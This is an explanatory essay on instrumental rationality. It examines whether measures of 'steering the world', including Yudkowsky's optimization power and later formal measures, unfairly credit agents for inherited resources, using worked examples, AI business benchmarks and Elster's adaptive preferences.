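# Instrumental Rationality as Steering the World Toward Preferred States, and the Problem of Unequal Resources

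## The definition and the problem of the heir

Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing means that serve one's own ends. The term implies no judgment about those ends, so it applies both to a commuter who leaves home in time to catch an early train and to a burglar who brings the right tools. Writers usually contrast it with epistemic rationality, which concerns how accurate a person's beliefs are. In a passage that Pacuit (2010) reproduces in the lecture slides *Rationality (Lecture 11)*, the philosopher Robert Nozick calls instrumental rationality "the default theory", the one part of rationality that everybody in the debate can take for granted. For Nozick, the open question was whether there is anything more to rationality.

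An influential definition by the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes instrumental rationality as steering the world toward states that the agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, or a computer program. The wording suggests rating agents by how preferred their final states are. By that measure, someone who inherits a fortune and manages it badly can still rank far above someone who began with almost nothing and made no mistakes. Whether this result counts against the definition or only against one reading of it depends on the exact meaning of the terms, most of which come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

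### States, preferences and utility

A state of the world is a way things might be, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, shows why the description must be full with the example of a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer. Nobody ranks one above the other in general, because the ranking depends on the hour, the food and the weather. People rank drinking coffee in a given situation against drinking beer in that situation. They also rank states they have no power to bring about. Marty, a character in the same chapter, would like no hurricane to strike Puerto Rico but can't control whether one does.

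An agent's ranking of possible states from worse to better is its preference ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the two conditions that such a ranking normally has to meet:

- Completeness: of any two states, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.

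Transitivity requires that someone who prefers a holiday in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, and one in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. Many philosophers doubt that rationality demands completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare any two options. It is far from obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity has a stronger defence. A traveller who preferred Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff would swap an Amsterdam ticket for one to Bangkok, swap that for one to Cardiff, and then pay a little extra to swap back to Amsterdam, ending up with the original ticket and less money.

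Utility is a number attached to each state, higher for states the agent prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Choices under risk also depend on how much better one state is than another, and Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure this with lotteries. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, that the traveller would find exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, and the numbers represent the same preferences.

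Expected utility extends the idea to actions whose results are uncertain. It is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*o*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P*ₐ(*o*) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U*(*o*) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. There is still a 40 percent chance that it doesn't rain and leaving the umbrella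 would have turned out better.

These numbers don't measure how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers can agree on the order of the three cities, and even on the three-quarters lottery, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it the best of three bad options. So anyone who wants to rank agents by how much utility they reached has a problem of units even before accounting for inheritance.

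### Yudkowsky's definition and the philosophers' definition

Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, dated 16 March 2009, is one of the founding texts of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. It defines instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". It also describes it as being "about steering reality" and "sending the future where you want it to go", and as the art of "choosing actions that lead to outcomes ranked higher in your preferences". Yudkowsky says that he sometimes calls this "winning", and that winning need not come at anyone's expense, because a person's values include whatever that person cares about, including other people.

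The standard philosophical account is shorter and puts less emphasis on results. Someone displays instrumental rationality insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013). The entry uses "means" for the actions, intentions and decisions that might make use of tools or resources, and not for the resources themselves, such as a million dollars, as everyday speech does. Under this convention, what an heir does with inherited money may be evidence of rationality, but merely having it is not.

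That still leaves room for dispute about what makes a means suitable. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and pours from a bottle that she believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. Her action fits her beliefs and her desire, but it won't get her a gin and tonic. Philosophers who care about coherence among a person's attitudes will find no fault in her, while those who ask what she has reason to do, given the facts, will say she has no reason to mix the drink.

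Pacuit's slides illustrate the same difficulty with a definition on which an action is rational if and only if it is an effective way to reach the agent's goal. A man checks three forecasts, all for a beautiful day, leaves his umbrella at home and gets soaked in a freak storm. Another man never looks at a forecast, follows the advice of his Ouija board and stays dry. By this definition, the first man acted irrationally and the second rationally. Pacuit therefore moves to a definition that requires the agent to choose the action because she soundly believes it offers the best prospect of reaching her goals. In a later lecture, *Rationality (Lecture 9)*, Pacuit (2011) adds that the option decision theory ranks best need not be the one that satisfies the agent's goals most.

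### Two readings of one sentence

The wording of Yudkowsky's definition supports two readings. On the achievement reading, an agent is more rational the higher it ranks the state it reaches, while on the choice reading, it is more rational the better it chooses among its options.

"Steering", like "achieving" and "winning", is a success word, so someone whose boat ends up on the rocks has not steered it into harbour. The LessWrong Wiki's *Rationality* puts even more weight on success. It refers to "choosing and implementing" actions, so a good plan that is never carried out doesn't count. Another page, *Rationality is systematized winning*, states that there are "actual criteria of success" and that rationalists should win. Such remarks were meant to stop people from defending a cherished method of reasoning after it had repeatedly failed them. Taken literally, though, they make the result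 the measure of the reasoner, and the economist Robin Hanson objected to a related score because it would reward wealth and power.

Other passages in the 2009 essay point to choice. Yudkowsky describes an art of choosing, and in technical terms he says that rational agents make decisions that "maximize the probabilistic expectation of a coherent utility function". A decision's expected utility is settled before anyone knows the outcome. He also says that decision theory applies equally whatever an agent's goals and available options are, so having more options does not in itself make an agent more rational. Toward the end he explains that he uses the word "rationality" to pick out "desirable patterns of thought", which inherited wealth is not.

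Much of the ambiguity comes from the word "higher", because the essay does not specify the comparison. The definition concerns choice if the comparison is with the other outcomes the same agent could have brought about, but achievement if it is with the outcomes other agents reached or with the whole range of possible states. The word "systematically" rules out a single stroke of luck, because a lucky winner will not keep winning, but not an inheritance, since a large fortune helps its owner in almost every undertaking, year after year.

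Other writers close the gap by adding a clause about resources. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), defines instrumental rationality as behaving so that one gets exactly what one most wants, "given the resources (physical and mental) available to you". The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, accepts that the rational move is the winning one but adds "given your starting resources, including knowledge". Raemon separately defines rationality as a discipline, the study and skill of finding ways of thinking that produce better beliefs and decisions. Raemon is fairly confident that Yudkowsky meant the same by the word in most of the Sequences, his series of essays on LessWrong, and quotes a 2012 passage in which Yudkowsky applies "rational" to methods of thinking that systematically promote accurate beliefs or the achievement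 of goals. The passage is decent evidence that Yudkowsky had methods in mind more than results, though he does not mention resources there. Raemon concedes that the talk of winning is at least superficially in tension with this definition.

Yudkowsky would probably not want a long argument about which reading is correct. He says in the essay that he is not there to dispute the meaning of a word, and he suggests that readers replace "rational" with the nonsense word "foozal" to see whether anything of substance changes. The advice is sound, but changing the word doesn't settle how much of the difference is the agents' own doing when two agents finish in different states.

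### Choice, resources and luck

Decision theory supplies a convenient way to put that question. In the usual set-up an action and the circumstances outside the agent's control together fix a single outcome, as the umbrella and the weather do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those circumstances "states", which is a different use of the word from the states that agents rank. For the present purpose it helps to split the circumstances in two. Some of them the agent holds at the start: money, time, tools, computing power, anything it can spend or use toward its ends. These are its resources. The rest is luck. This gives

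outcome = *f*(choice, starting resources, luck)

Under the achievement reading, an agent's score depends on the outcome, and so on everything that contributed to it. Under the choice reading, the score depends only on the agent's choice. Resources still matter because they determine which actions are available to the agent (its option set), but a larger option set does not by itself raise the score.

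Resources thus determine both what the agent can choose and how much a given choice yields. They can also change which choice is good. Daniel Bernoulli noted in 1738 that it makes sense for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but losing 9,000 would hurt the pauper far more than the gain would please him, since each further ducat matters less the more one has. If the rich man buys the ticket and the pauper declines, both have chosen well, though either may be richer or poorer a year later.

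Lottery Planet, an example from a reader's comment on Luke Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *rationality and winning*, shows how luck can mislead an observer who judges decision-makers by their results. Nearly everyone on the planet leads a miserable life. Lottery tickets offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize but lose money on average, so the rational advice is not to buy them. Yet the few happy inhabitants all bought tickets, so an observer who ranked everyone by the states they reached would put a handful of poor decision-makers at the top. Comparing group averages corrects for this kind of luck, because ticket buyers do worse on average than people who abstained. It does not correct for differences in starting resources in the same way. If every member of a group inherited money, the group's average still reflects that advantage.

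### Anna and Ben

The following example leaves out luck to isolate the effect of resources. Anna inherits $1,000,000 and puts it in an account that pays 2 percent a year. She could instead invest in a fund that pays 8 percent and requires at least $100,000. Ben has $1,000, compares every product he can buy with it, and picks the best one, which pays 6 percent. All returns are certain, and both people want only to have more money after one year.

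| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Best option open | 8% fund | 6% product |
| Option chosen | 2% account | 6% product |
| Money after one year | $1,020,000 | $1,060 |

The last assumption solves the problem of units. Anna and Ben have no plans for the money, and each ranks states only by the balance on the last day, so dollars can serve as a common scale for their two preference orderings. Real people want money for what they can do with it. Their preferences depend on their plans, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a person's choice between a load of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture.

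Anna is much more rational than Ben on the achievement reading, but less rational on the choice reading. Ben took the best option he had, while Anna passed over one that would have left her with $1,080,000.

With luck removed, the formula gives the outcome as the starting money multiplied by one plus the rate of return. If Ben's product had accepted any sum, Anna's million would have grown to $1,060,000 in it, so her choice of account cost her $40,000. At Ben's rate, the difference in starting money alone would have put her $1,058,940 ahead. Subtracting the $40,000 leaves $1,018,940, the actual gap between their final balances, so Anna's inheritance accounts for more than her whole lead, and her decision reduced it.

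Anna would have to lose about 99.9 percent of her fortune in the year to finish level with Ben, and Ben would need a return of 101,900 percent to finish level with her. Short of results that extreme, the achievement reading ranks them in the same order, whatever they decide.

If both had started with $1,000,000 and the same options, the two readings would agree, because whoever ended with more must have chosen better. The heir is a problem for the achievement reading only when agents start with unequal resources, as they nearly always do in practice.

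### Why anyone compares agents

People have practical reasons to compare agents, though they could instead rank nobody and let each agent work on its own decisions.

People often compare results to find out whom to imitate. Someone with $1,000 who looks at final balances will want to learn from Anna, but her method is to use a 2 percent account. Her inheritance can't be copied, which is why Muehlhauser's recommendation to inherit a billion dollars works as a joke. On Lottery Planet, choosing role models this way leads people to buy lottery tickets. For imitation, the useful comparison isolates the part of a person's success that would carry over to someone in different circumstances.

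Organisations have run workshops on better decision-making for years, and some people want to know whether this training works. Raemon considers graduates' success in life a poor test, because the feedback is slow and "random environmental variables" probably swamp the effect of the training. Success also need not depend much on reasoning, since sometimes the way to win is to copy the neighbours and work hard. A reader of Muehlhauser's post adds that even if training raises a person's chances considerably, most successful people will be untrained, because there are so many more untrained people. A casual look at who is rich will therefore suggest that the training is useless. A few heirs in either group would make the comparison almost uninformative. The organisers would need to know how well people chose, or at least to compare people who began with similar means.

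Finally, engineers compare agents to rate designs, and unlike everyone else, they can decide what each agent starts with. *Business Arena* (2026) gave 15 AI models $80,000 each to run a business in the same simulated market, and ranked them by their final net worth averaged over ten runs. The averages ranged from $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro down to $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5, and the models lost money in 51 percent of all runs. In the formula's terms, the designers held starting resources fixed and averaged out much of the luck, so the remaining differences largely reflected how well the models chose. A strategy designed by human experts reached $436,195 in the same market, which showed that more than twice the best model's average was attainable.

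Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which scores AI models on their bank balance after a simulated year of running a vending machine, illustrates how much luck can remain in a score. On its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 averages about $11,200 over five runs and Claude Opus 4.7 about $10,900, but the margin of error on the first figure alone is roughly $2,100 either way. The lead is too small to establish that one model decides better than the other. More runs would narrow the margin, but Anna and Ben each get only one year, with one starting balance and one final balance. Any allowance for the difference between a million dollars and a thousand therefore has to be built into the comparison itself.

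## Scoring how far an agent steers the world

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a score for how far an agent has steered the world, based on the agent's preference ordering and a measure of how many states were possible. Because the score uses no utilities, it seems to offer a way to compare agents who want different things. Dollars worked for comparing Anna and Ben only because both wanted nothing but money. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't specify which states to count, and that choice determines whether an heir also gets credit for the inheritance.

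### Counting states

Yudkowsky thinks of steering as hitting a small target in a large space. The target consists of every state that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it reached. Dividing the number of those states by the number of all possible states gives the relative size of the target, and optimization power is the base-two logarithm of the inverse:

optimization power = log₂(all possible states ÷ states ranked at least as high as the one reached)

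The score is measured in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageably small. For example, randomly shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who published a critique of the score in June 2012, illustrates the score with eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, which the agent ranks in that order.

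| State reached | States ranked at least as high | Share of all states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

Scores for independent tasks add up. An agent that hits a target covering a quarter of the states in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits) has hit a target covering one thirty-second of the combinations, which is worth 5 bits. As a result, a machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle scores 3 bits on one puzzle and 6 bits on two, although it is no better at puzzles. A rich agent can run many projects at once, and each adds to its total.

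Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He offered the idea as a standard to reason with, much as people use expected utility without being able to calculate it for every plan.

### The billionaire and the idiot king

In the first comment under the post, Robin Hanson objects that he sees nothing so far that distinguishes the score from wealth and power, since rich and powerful people can also bring about results that looked improbable beforehand. A billionaire who wants a house on one particular hill may need only a phone call to get it. The call scores highly because the house is one of very many places she might have lived, and the formula ignores how little thought the call took. In the extreme case, someone owns a button that produces their favourite of all possible worlds. Pressing it takes no more skill than pressing a button that produces a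 taco, but it scores far more bits.

Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since a person who buys an iPhone relies on the engineers who designed it. That explains how people can use money to hit small targets, but it also means that the buyer's score includes the engineers' work, which is Hanson's complaint. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in any one domain, and that he would address this in his next post, which divides the score by the resources used.

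Armstrong accepts the consequence that Hanson found troubling. He says in his critique that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program running across the whole internet has more than a much better program running on Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the 1940s. He accepts this because he wants to measure how powerful a system is, not how powerful it would be in other circumstances. This makes sense for someone worried about dangerous AI, because a mediocre program in control of millions of computers can do a great deal of harm even if it would be harmless on a laptop.

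A few weeks earlier, a discussion under Armstrong's question *How to measure optimisation power* had clarified what such a score applies to. One reader complained that a program that tries every possible solution would get the maximum score. The reply was that this was true only with enough time and computing power, and that the same program would score close to zero if someone were going to smash the machine in a year. The score therefore belongs to the whole system of agent, code, hardware and power supply. By the same logic, the king's score belongs to the king together with his army and treasury, so it may be a good reason to fear the kingdom without being a reason to take the king's advice.

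Luck causes similar trouble. As a reader of Armstrong's critique pointed out, a lottery winner gets a high score for a bad decision.

### What would have happened otherwise

The formula above assumes that all states are equally likely. Yudkowsky's fuller definition replaces this with a baseline, the assumed probabilities of outcomes without the agent's steering. He describes the score as a measure of how improbable the result is "in the absence of optimization". If *P*₀ stands for the baseline probability, then

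optimization power = −log₂ *P*₀(a state ranked at least as high as the one reached)

Suppose a robot leaves a room tidy, and the chance of a tidy room without the robot would have been 1 in 2,048. The robot scores 11 bits. If the owner tidies every other day anyway, so that the chance would have been one half, the robot scores 1 bit for the same tidy room.

Counting every imaginable state equally can also produce badly wrong scores. Suppose an agent wants only that the laws of physics continue to hold. We can imagine an enormous number of ways for them to break, and if each counts as much as the single state in which they hold, the agent gets an enormous score for something it had no part in. Under a realistic baseline, its score is zero, because the laws would have held anyway.

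The heir's score depends on the baseline. Suppose Anna and Ben's society has 1,024 wealth levels with the same number of people at each, so a person picked at random is equally likely to be at any of them. Anna finishes at the fourth level from the top and scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. Ben finishes at the 512th level from the top and scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 512) = 1 bit.

We can now count only the final balances that Anna and Ben could each have reached from their own starting money. The levels are broad, so several of these balances can fall within one level. Anna could have reached sixteen balances with her million, and she ends with the eighth best, so she scores log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit. Ben could have reached four with his thousand, and he ends with the best, so he scores log₂(4 ÷ 1) = 2 bits.

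| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Score among all 1,024 wealth levels | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| Balances within reach | 16 | 4 |
| Position of the balance reached | 8th | 1st |
| Score among balances within reach | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Highest score within reach | 4 bits | 2 bits |

The order is reversed, although nobody's money has changed. If we count all the wealth levels, we compare Anna with a random member of society, who probably inherited nothing, so the inheritance adds to her score. If we count only the balances within reach, we compare her with someone who has her million and chooses at random, so the inheritance adds nothing. The phrase "in the absence of optimization" does not settle which comparison is right, because a world without Anna's steering could be one where nobody left her any money or one where she has the million and picks an account blindly. Yudkowsky's score fits the achievement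 reading if the first world is the baseline and the choice reading if the second is.

A baseline can be hard to construct outside a toy example. Yudkowsky elsewhere describes a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. He could score the driver against random turns, which he doesn't believe would get them to the airport, but he would have to set aside his knowledge that the driver is trying to get there while keeping everything else he knows. No general method exists for setting aside exactly that much. Armstrong ran into the same problem when comparing final states. A complete description of a final state includes whether the agent exists, so a state with the agent and a state without it can match only if someone decides which differences to ignore.

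### Perfect choices, unequal scores

Counting only the balances each agent could reach corrects the ranking of Anna and Ben, but it doesn't remove Anna's advantage. If she had chosen perfectly, she would have scored log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Ben did choose perfectly and scored 2 bits, the most he could score with four balances within reach. When both agents choose perfectly, the richer one still scores higher because money buys more options.

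One repair is to divide each score by the highest one the agent could have obtained, but the result can then rise just because the agent has more bad options. Under this rule, Ben gets 2/2 = 1, Anna gets 1/4, and anyone who chooses perfectly gets 1. Suppose a bank now offers Anna sixteen more accounts, all worse than the one she holds. Her balance becomes the eighth best of 32, which scores 2 bits out of a possible 5, so her result rises from 0.25 to 0.4 even though her decision is the same and she is no richer.

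In a LessWrong discussion, two readers arrived at a measure that takes account of how much better one option is than another. It subtracts the average expected utility of the agent's options from the expected utility the agent obtained, then divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the options' expected utilities vary. One of the readers wanted to separate the measure from power in the ordinary sense, because a man in a prison cell isn't less intelligent for having less freedom. If the options are evenly spaced in value, Ben scores 1.34 and Anna 0.11, while a perfect Anna would have scored 1.63. Her maximum score is now about a fifth higher than Ben's, not double, as before. Regret, the shortfall from the best available option, would be zero for both Ben and a perfect Anna.

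The number of possible outcomes distorts the original score in the same way. Armstrong credits another LessWrong reader, Tim Tyler, with noticing this, and gives the example of an agent that has to print a whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. The agent scores about 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and about 66 if it can handle twenty. The decision is equally easy in both cases, and the score rises only because the agent could have printed more numbers that are worse.

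The score also doesn't measure how hard a problem is. A participant in the 2012 discussion compared finding the number that must be added to *x* to give *z* with finding variable values that make a logical formula true. A pocket calculator can do the first, but nobody knows a method that does the second quickly for every formula. Both tasks can easily be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success in each, and then their solutions score the same number of bits.

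Armstrong complained that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. He did not fear an AI whose plan was ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better. Another reader defended the score. If half of all solutions to a problem achieve at least 99 percent of the possible value, one bit is enough to get there, and a hundred more bits can add at most 1 percent, because the problem leaves so little to gain. The defence is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a difference in bits shows how much better off an agent is. Anna's lead of 7 bits across all the wealth levels shows that her state is rarer than Ben's, but not how much more she values it.

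### Gambles

A ranking omits how much better one state is than another, and an agent that faces risk needs that information. Suppose an action in Armstrong's eight-state example leads to X7 or X4 with equal probability. Averaging their scores of 3 bits and 1 bit gives the action 2 bits, the same as reaching X6 for certain. If the utility of X7 rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes vastly better than X6, but both still score 2 bits because the order of the states is the same. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, reaching X6 for certain becomes vastly better than the gamble, and the scores still don't change.

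Armstrong tried two other ways of scoring the gamble. The first adds 1 bit for the uncertainty between two equally likely results, because the formula resembles the one for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gamble then scores 3 bits, the same as certainty of X7, although half the time it leads to something worse. The second treats every possible gamble as an outcome in its own right. There are infinitely many gambles among the eight states, so the baseline probability of hitting exactly X7 falls to zero and the score for X7 becomes infinite.

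Averaging bits can favour the worse action, as in a case with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action leads to the middle outcome for certain and has an expected utility of 3. Another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability and has an expected utility of 2. The certain outcome scores log₂(3 ÷ 2), about 0.58 bits. The gamble scores either 0 or 1.58 bits, for an average of 0.79. An agent that tried to maximise its average score would therefore take the gamble, despite its lower expected utility.

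This matters for comparing rich and poor, because people with different means often have good reason to accept different risks. A participant in the 2012 discussion imagined playing the stock market to maximise either dollars or the logarithm of dollars. Both goals rank all final balances in the same order, so a given balance gets the same optimization power score under either one. But the two goals can lead to different choices between gambles, as differences in wealth do for Bernoulli's rich man and pauper.

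Yudkowsky anticipated part of the difficulty. He adds in his post that someone who knows an agent's utility function and the probable consequences of its plans can score the plan instead of the outcome. A plan scores higher when fewer possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. On Lottery Planet, a winner's final state would earn many bits, but the plan of buying a ticket would earn few, since most other plans are better on average. Scoring plans removes luck and moves the score a long way toward the choice reading. It does not remove the effect of resources, because someone still has to decide whether to compare Ben's plans with every plan anyone could follow or only with those a thousand dollars can pay for.

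### Later attempts at a measure

By 2014 nobody had produced a formal definition of optimization power that others had agreed to use. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a LessWrong reader complained that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* relies on the term but explains it only through equally vague terms. Armstrong replied that it was a good informal concept, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody took it too literally.

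*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) revisited the problem to account for utilities. If the second-best of three outcomes is almost as good as the best, reaching it should count for more than if it is barely better than the worst. But utility functions have no natural zero or unit, so doubling every utility or adding ten to each must not change a sensible score.

The post tries measuring all utilities from the worst outcome. It then calculates what share of the utility expected under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converts that share to bits as before. Changing the units of utility doesn't affect this score, but it depends heavily on which outcome is worst. For example, if three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 and an agent reaches the best, that outcome contributes two thirds of the total, so the score is 0.58 bits. If the list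 also includes a disaster worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening, each of the three outcomes is about a thousand units above the worst. The best then contributes only about a third of the total, and the score rises to 1.58 bits. An outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score. The post describes this fault as a way to make the score arbitrarily low, but in this example it raises the score.

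John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, had found a way to translate utility into bits. He assigned outcomes artificial probabilities that double with each extra unit of utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a code designed for those probabilities. The translation is exact, but each bit is one unit of utility. Doubling the utilities therefore doubles the bits, so using them to measure steering brings back the problem of units.

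A sequel in August 2023 set out six formal conditions for a good measure:

- Small changes in probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number has no effect.
- Adding the same number to all utilities has no effect.
- An action scores zero if it leaves expected utility where the baseline put it.
- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
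- If an agent picks between two actions at random, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by the probabilities.

The sequel proves that a measure meets all six conditions only if it is expected utility on a particular scale, with the baseline at zero. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility over the baseline by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The researchers had hoped for a measure that would reveal more than expected utility does, as Claude Shannon's information theory revealed more than the probabilities it started from. They took the proof as moderately strong evidence that no measure meeting all six would do so.

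If we apply a measure of this kind to Anna's and Ben's returns, with dollars as utility and idle money as the baseline, Anna's score is her $20,000 gain and Ben's is his $60 gain. The measure excludes Anna's original million but includes what it earned, so her score is about 333 times Ben's even though she chose badly and he chose well.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. His proposal defines an action's disturbance as how much it changes the baseline probabilities of outcomes, whether or not the agent likes the changes. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high as the action's. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a slight gain therefore gets credit only for the disturbance the gain required. The proposal meets the other five conditions, but an heir still gets credit for an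 inheritance unless the baseline includes it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. To allow for incompetence, the paper compares the behaviour with models of an agent at every level of skill and uses the model that predicts best. In its simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. The mouse scores 0.28 bits if it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time and 1 bit if it always does. Doubling the value of the cheese changes neither score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

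This measure clearly distinguishes Anna from Ben. With four options and a single best one, Ben's choice scores 2 bits. Anna's eighth-best choice out of sixteen scores less than 0.01 bits if the options are evenly spaced, because someone who didn't care about money would be expected to do almost as well. But if Anna chose perfectly, she would again score 4 bits. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum for a single decision is the logarithm of the number of options. This suits their purpose, because a larger decision problem gives an agent more opportunity to show that it has a goal. But the measure would still favour the heir if it were used to score how good decisions are.

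### Agents who want different things

So far Anna and Ben have wanted the same thing. Counting states is most attractive when agents want different things, because we then can't compare their utilities. The end points of each agent's scale are arbitrary, as with the traveller's three cities, so if one agent reaches a utility of 3 and another a utility of 5, we can't tell from those numbers which did better. *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* points out that, for the same reason, adding up everyone's utilities gives no definite result.

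Watching how people choose doesn't supply the missing scale. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* separates comparisons of level, such as whether Anna is as well off in one state as Ben is in another, from comparisons of difference, such as whether one change would benefit Anna as much as another would benefit Ben. Anna's choices reveal how strongly she prefers one thing to another relative to her other preferences, but not how strong any of her preferences are compared with Ben's.

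The zero-one rule imposes a common scale by assigning 1 to the top of each person's utility function and 0 to the bottom. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that preferences can be compared only by this rule, and that the rule is unfair. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments for the first claim fail. The rule can seem unfair because, if the best thing one person can imagine is a good cup of coffee and the best thing another can imagine is the recovery of a sick child, it counts the two as equal successes.

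Optimization power is a similar measure. It replaces utilities with positions in a ranking, so every agent's worst state scores zero and, if there are no ties, every agent's best state scores the same maximum. The scores can be compared across agents, but they measure how improbable each agent's success was, which depends on what the agent wanted.

Armstrong illustrates this with two copies of one system. The first wants to compose a brilliant sonnet, and the second wants to do so while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. He says the first has more optimization power, even though the two are equally able and the second is plausibly more dangerous. A reader objected that a sonnet in Andromeda is the smaller target and so takes more optimization power to achieve.

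Some invented numbers show that both have a point. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely states, eight of which contain a brilliant sonnet, and in one of those eight the poet is in Andromeda. A poet who doesn't mind where the sonnet is written scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 8) = 7 bits by writing it on Earth. A poet who wants to write it in Andromeda would score 10 bits by doing so, as the objection implies, but it can't get there. If it regards every other state as an equal failure, all 1,024 states rank at least as high as the one it reaches, and it scores zero. If it ranks a sonnet on Earth second best, it also scores 7 bits, so its ambition lowers its score only if it places no value on what it can achieve.

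The score is meant to measure whether an agent reached what it wanted. Giving the two copies equal scores because they would do equally well if someone exchanged their goals would measure the system's design instead. One reader of the 2023 posts concluded that comparisons make sense only between agents with the same utility function. Designers of experiments can arrange that, as *Business Arena* did when it ranked every model by net worth, but people already have their own goals.

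The score can therefore favour agents who want little, but a high score requires them to want something specific and within reach. An agent that is easy to please has a large target, and hitting a large target earns few bits. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best strategy's score fell. By contrast, someone whose ideal state is exactly their current evening at home in front of the television can score very highly without doing anything, because that state is a tiny target among all possible states.

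Ben could do something similar. At the 512th wealth level he scores 1 bit. If he stops caring about having more, the 511 levels above him become exactly as good as his own. All 512 levels still rank at least as high as the one he reached, so his score stays at 1 bit. But if he comes to see greater wealth as a burden and prefers his present level to every other, only that level counts, and his score rises to 10 bits, above Anna's 8, even though his wealth hasn't changed. Under the zero-one rule, either change in his preferences would give him the top score.

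In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) examines this kind of change and calls the resulting preferences adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Strictly speaking, the fox is mistaken about the grapes. As Richard Holton explains in a preface to the 2016 edition, it could instead have stopped wanting them, or formed a desire not to eat them, and then its desire would be satisfied without any mistake. If satisfying desires is all that matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be as good as changing the world to satisfy it.

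Elster resists that conclusion. In the title chapter, *Sour grapes*, he asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the test of a just society when people tend to adjust their aspirations to their possibilities. A utilitarian who looks only at the fox's preferences would find no loss in keeping the grapes from it, but the fox dislikes them only because it was convinced it couldn't have them. Elster distinguishes this from the case of a Stoic or a Buddhist, who may deliberately try to want only what the world provides, which can be a rational way of planning one's character. The fox's desires adjust to its circumstances without its choosing or noticing.

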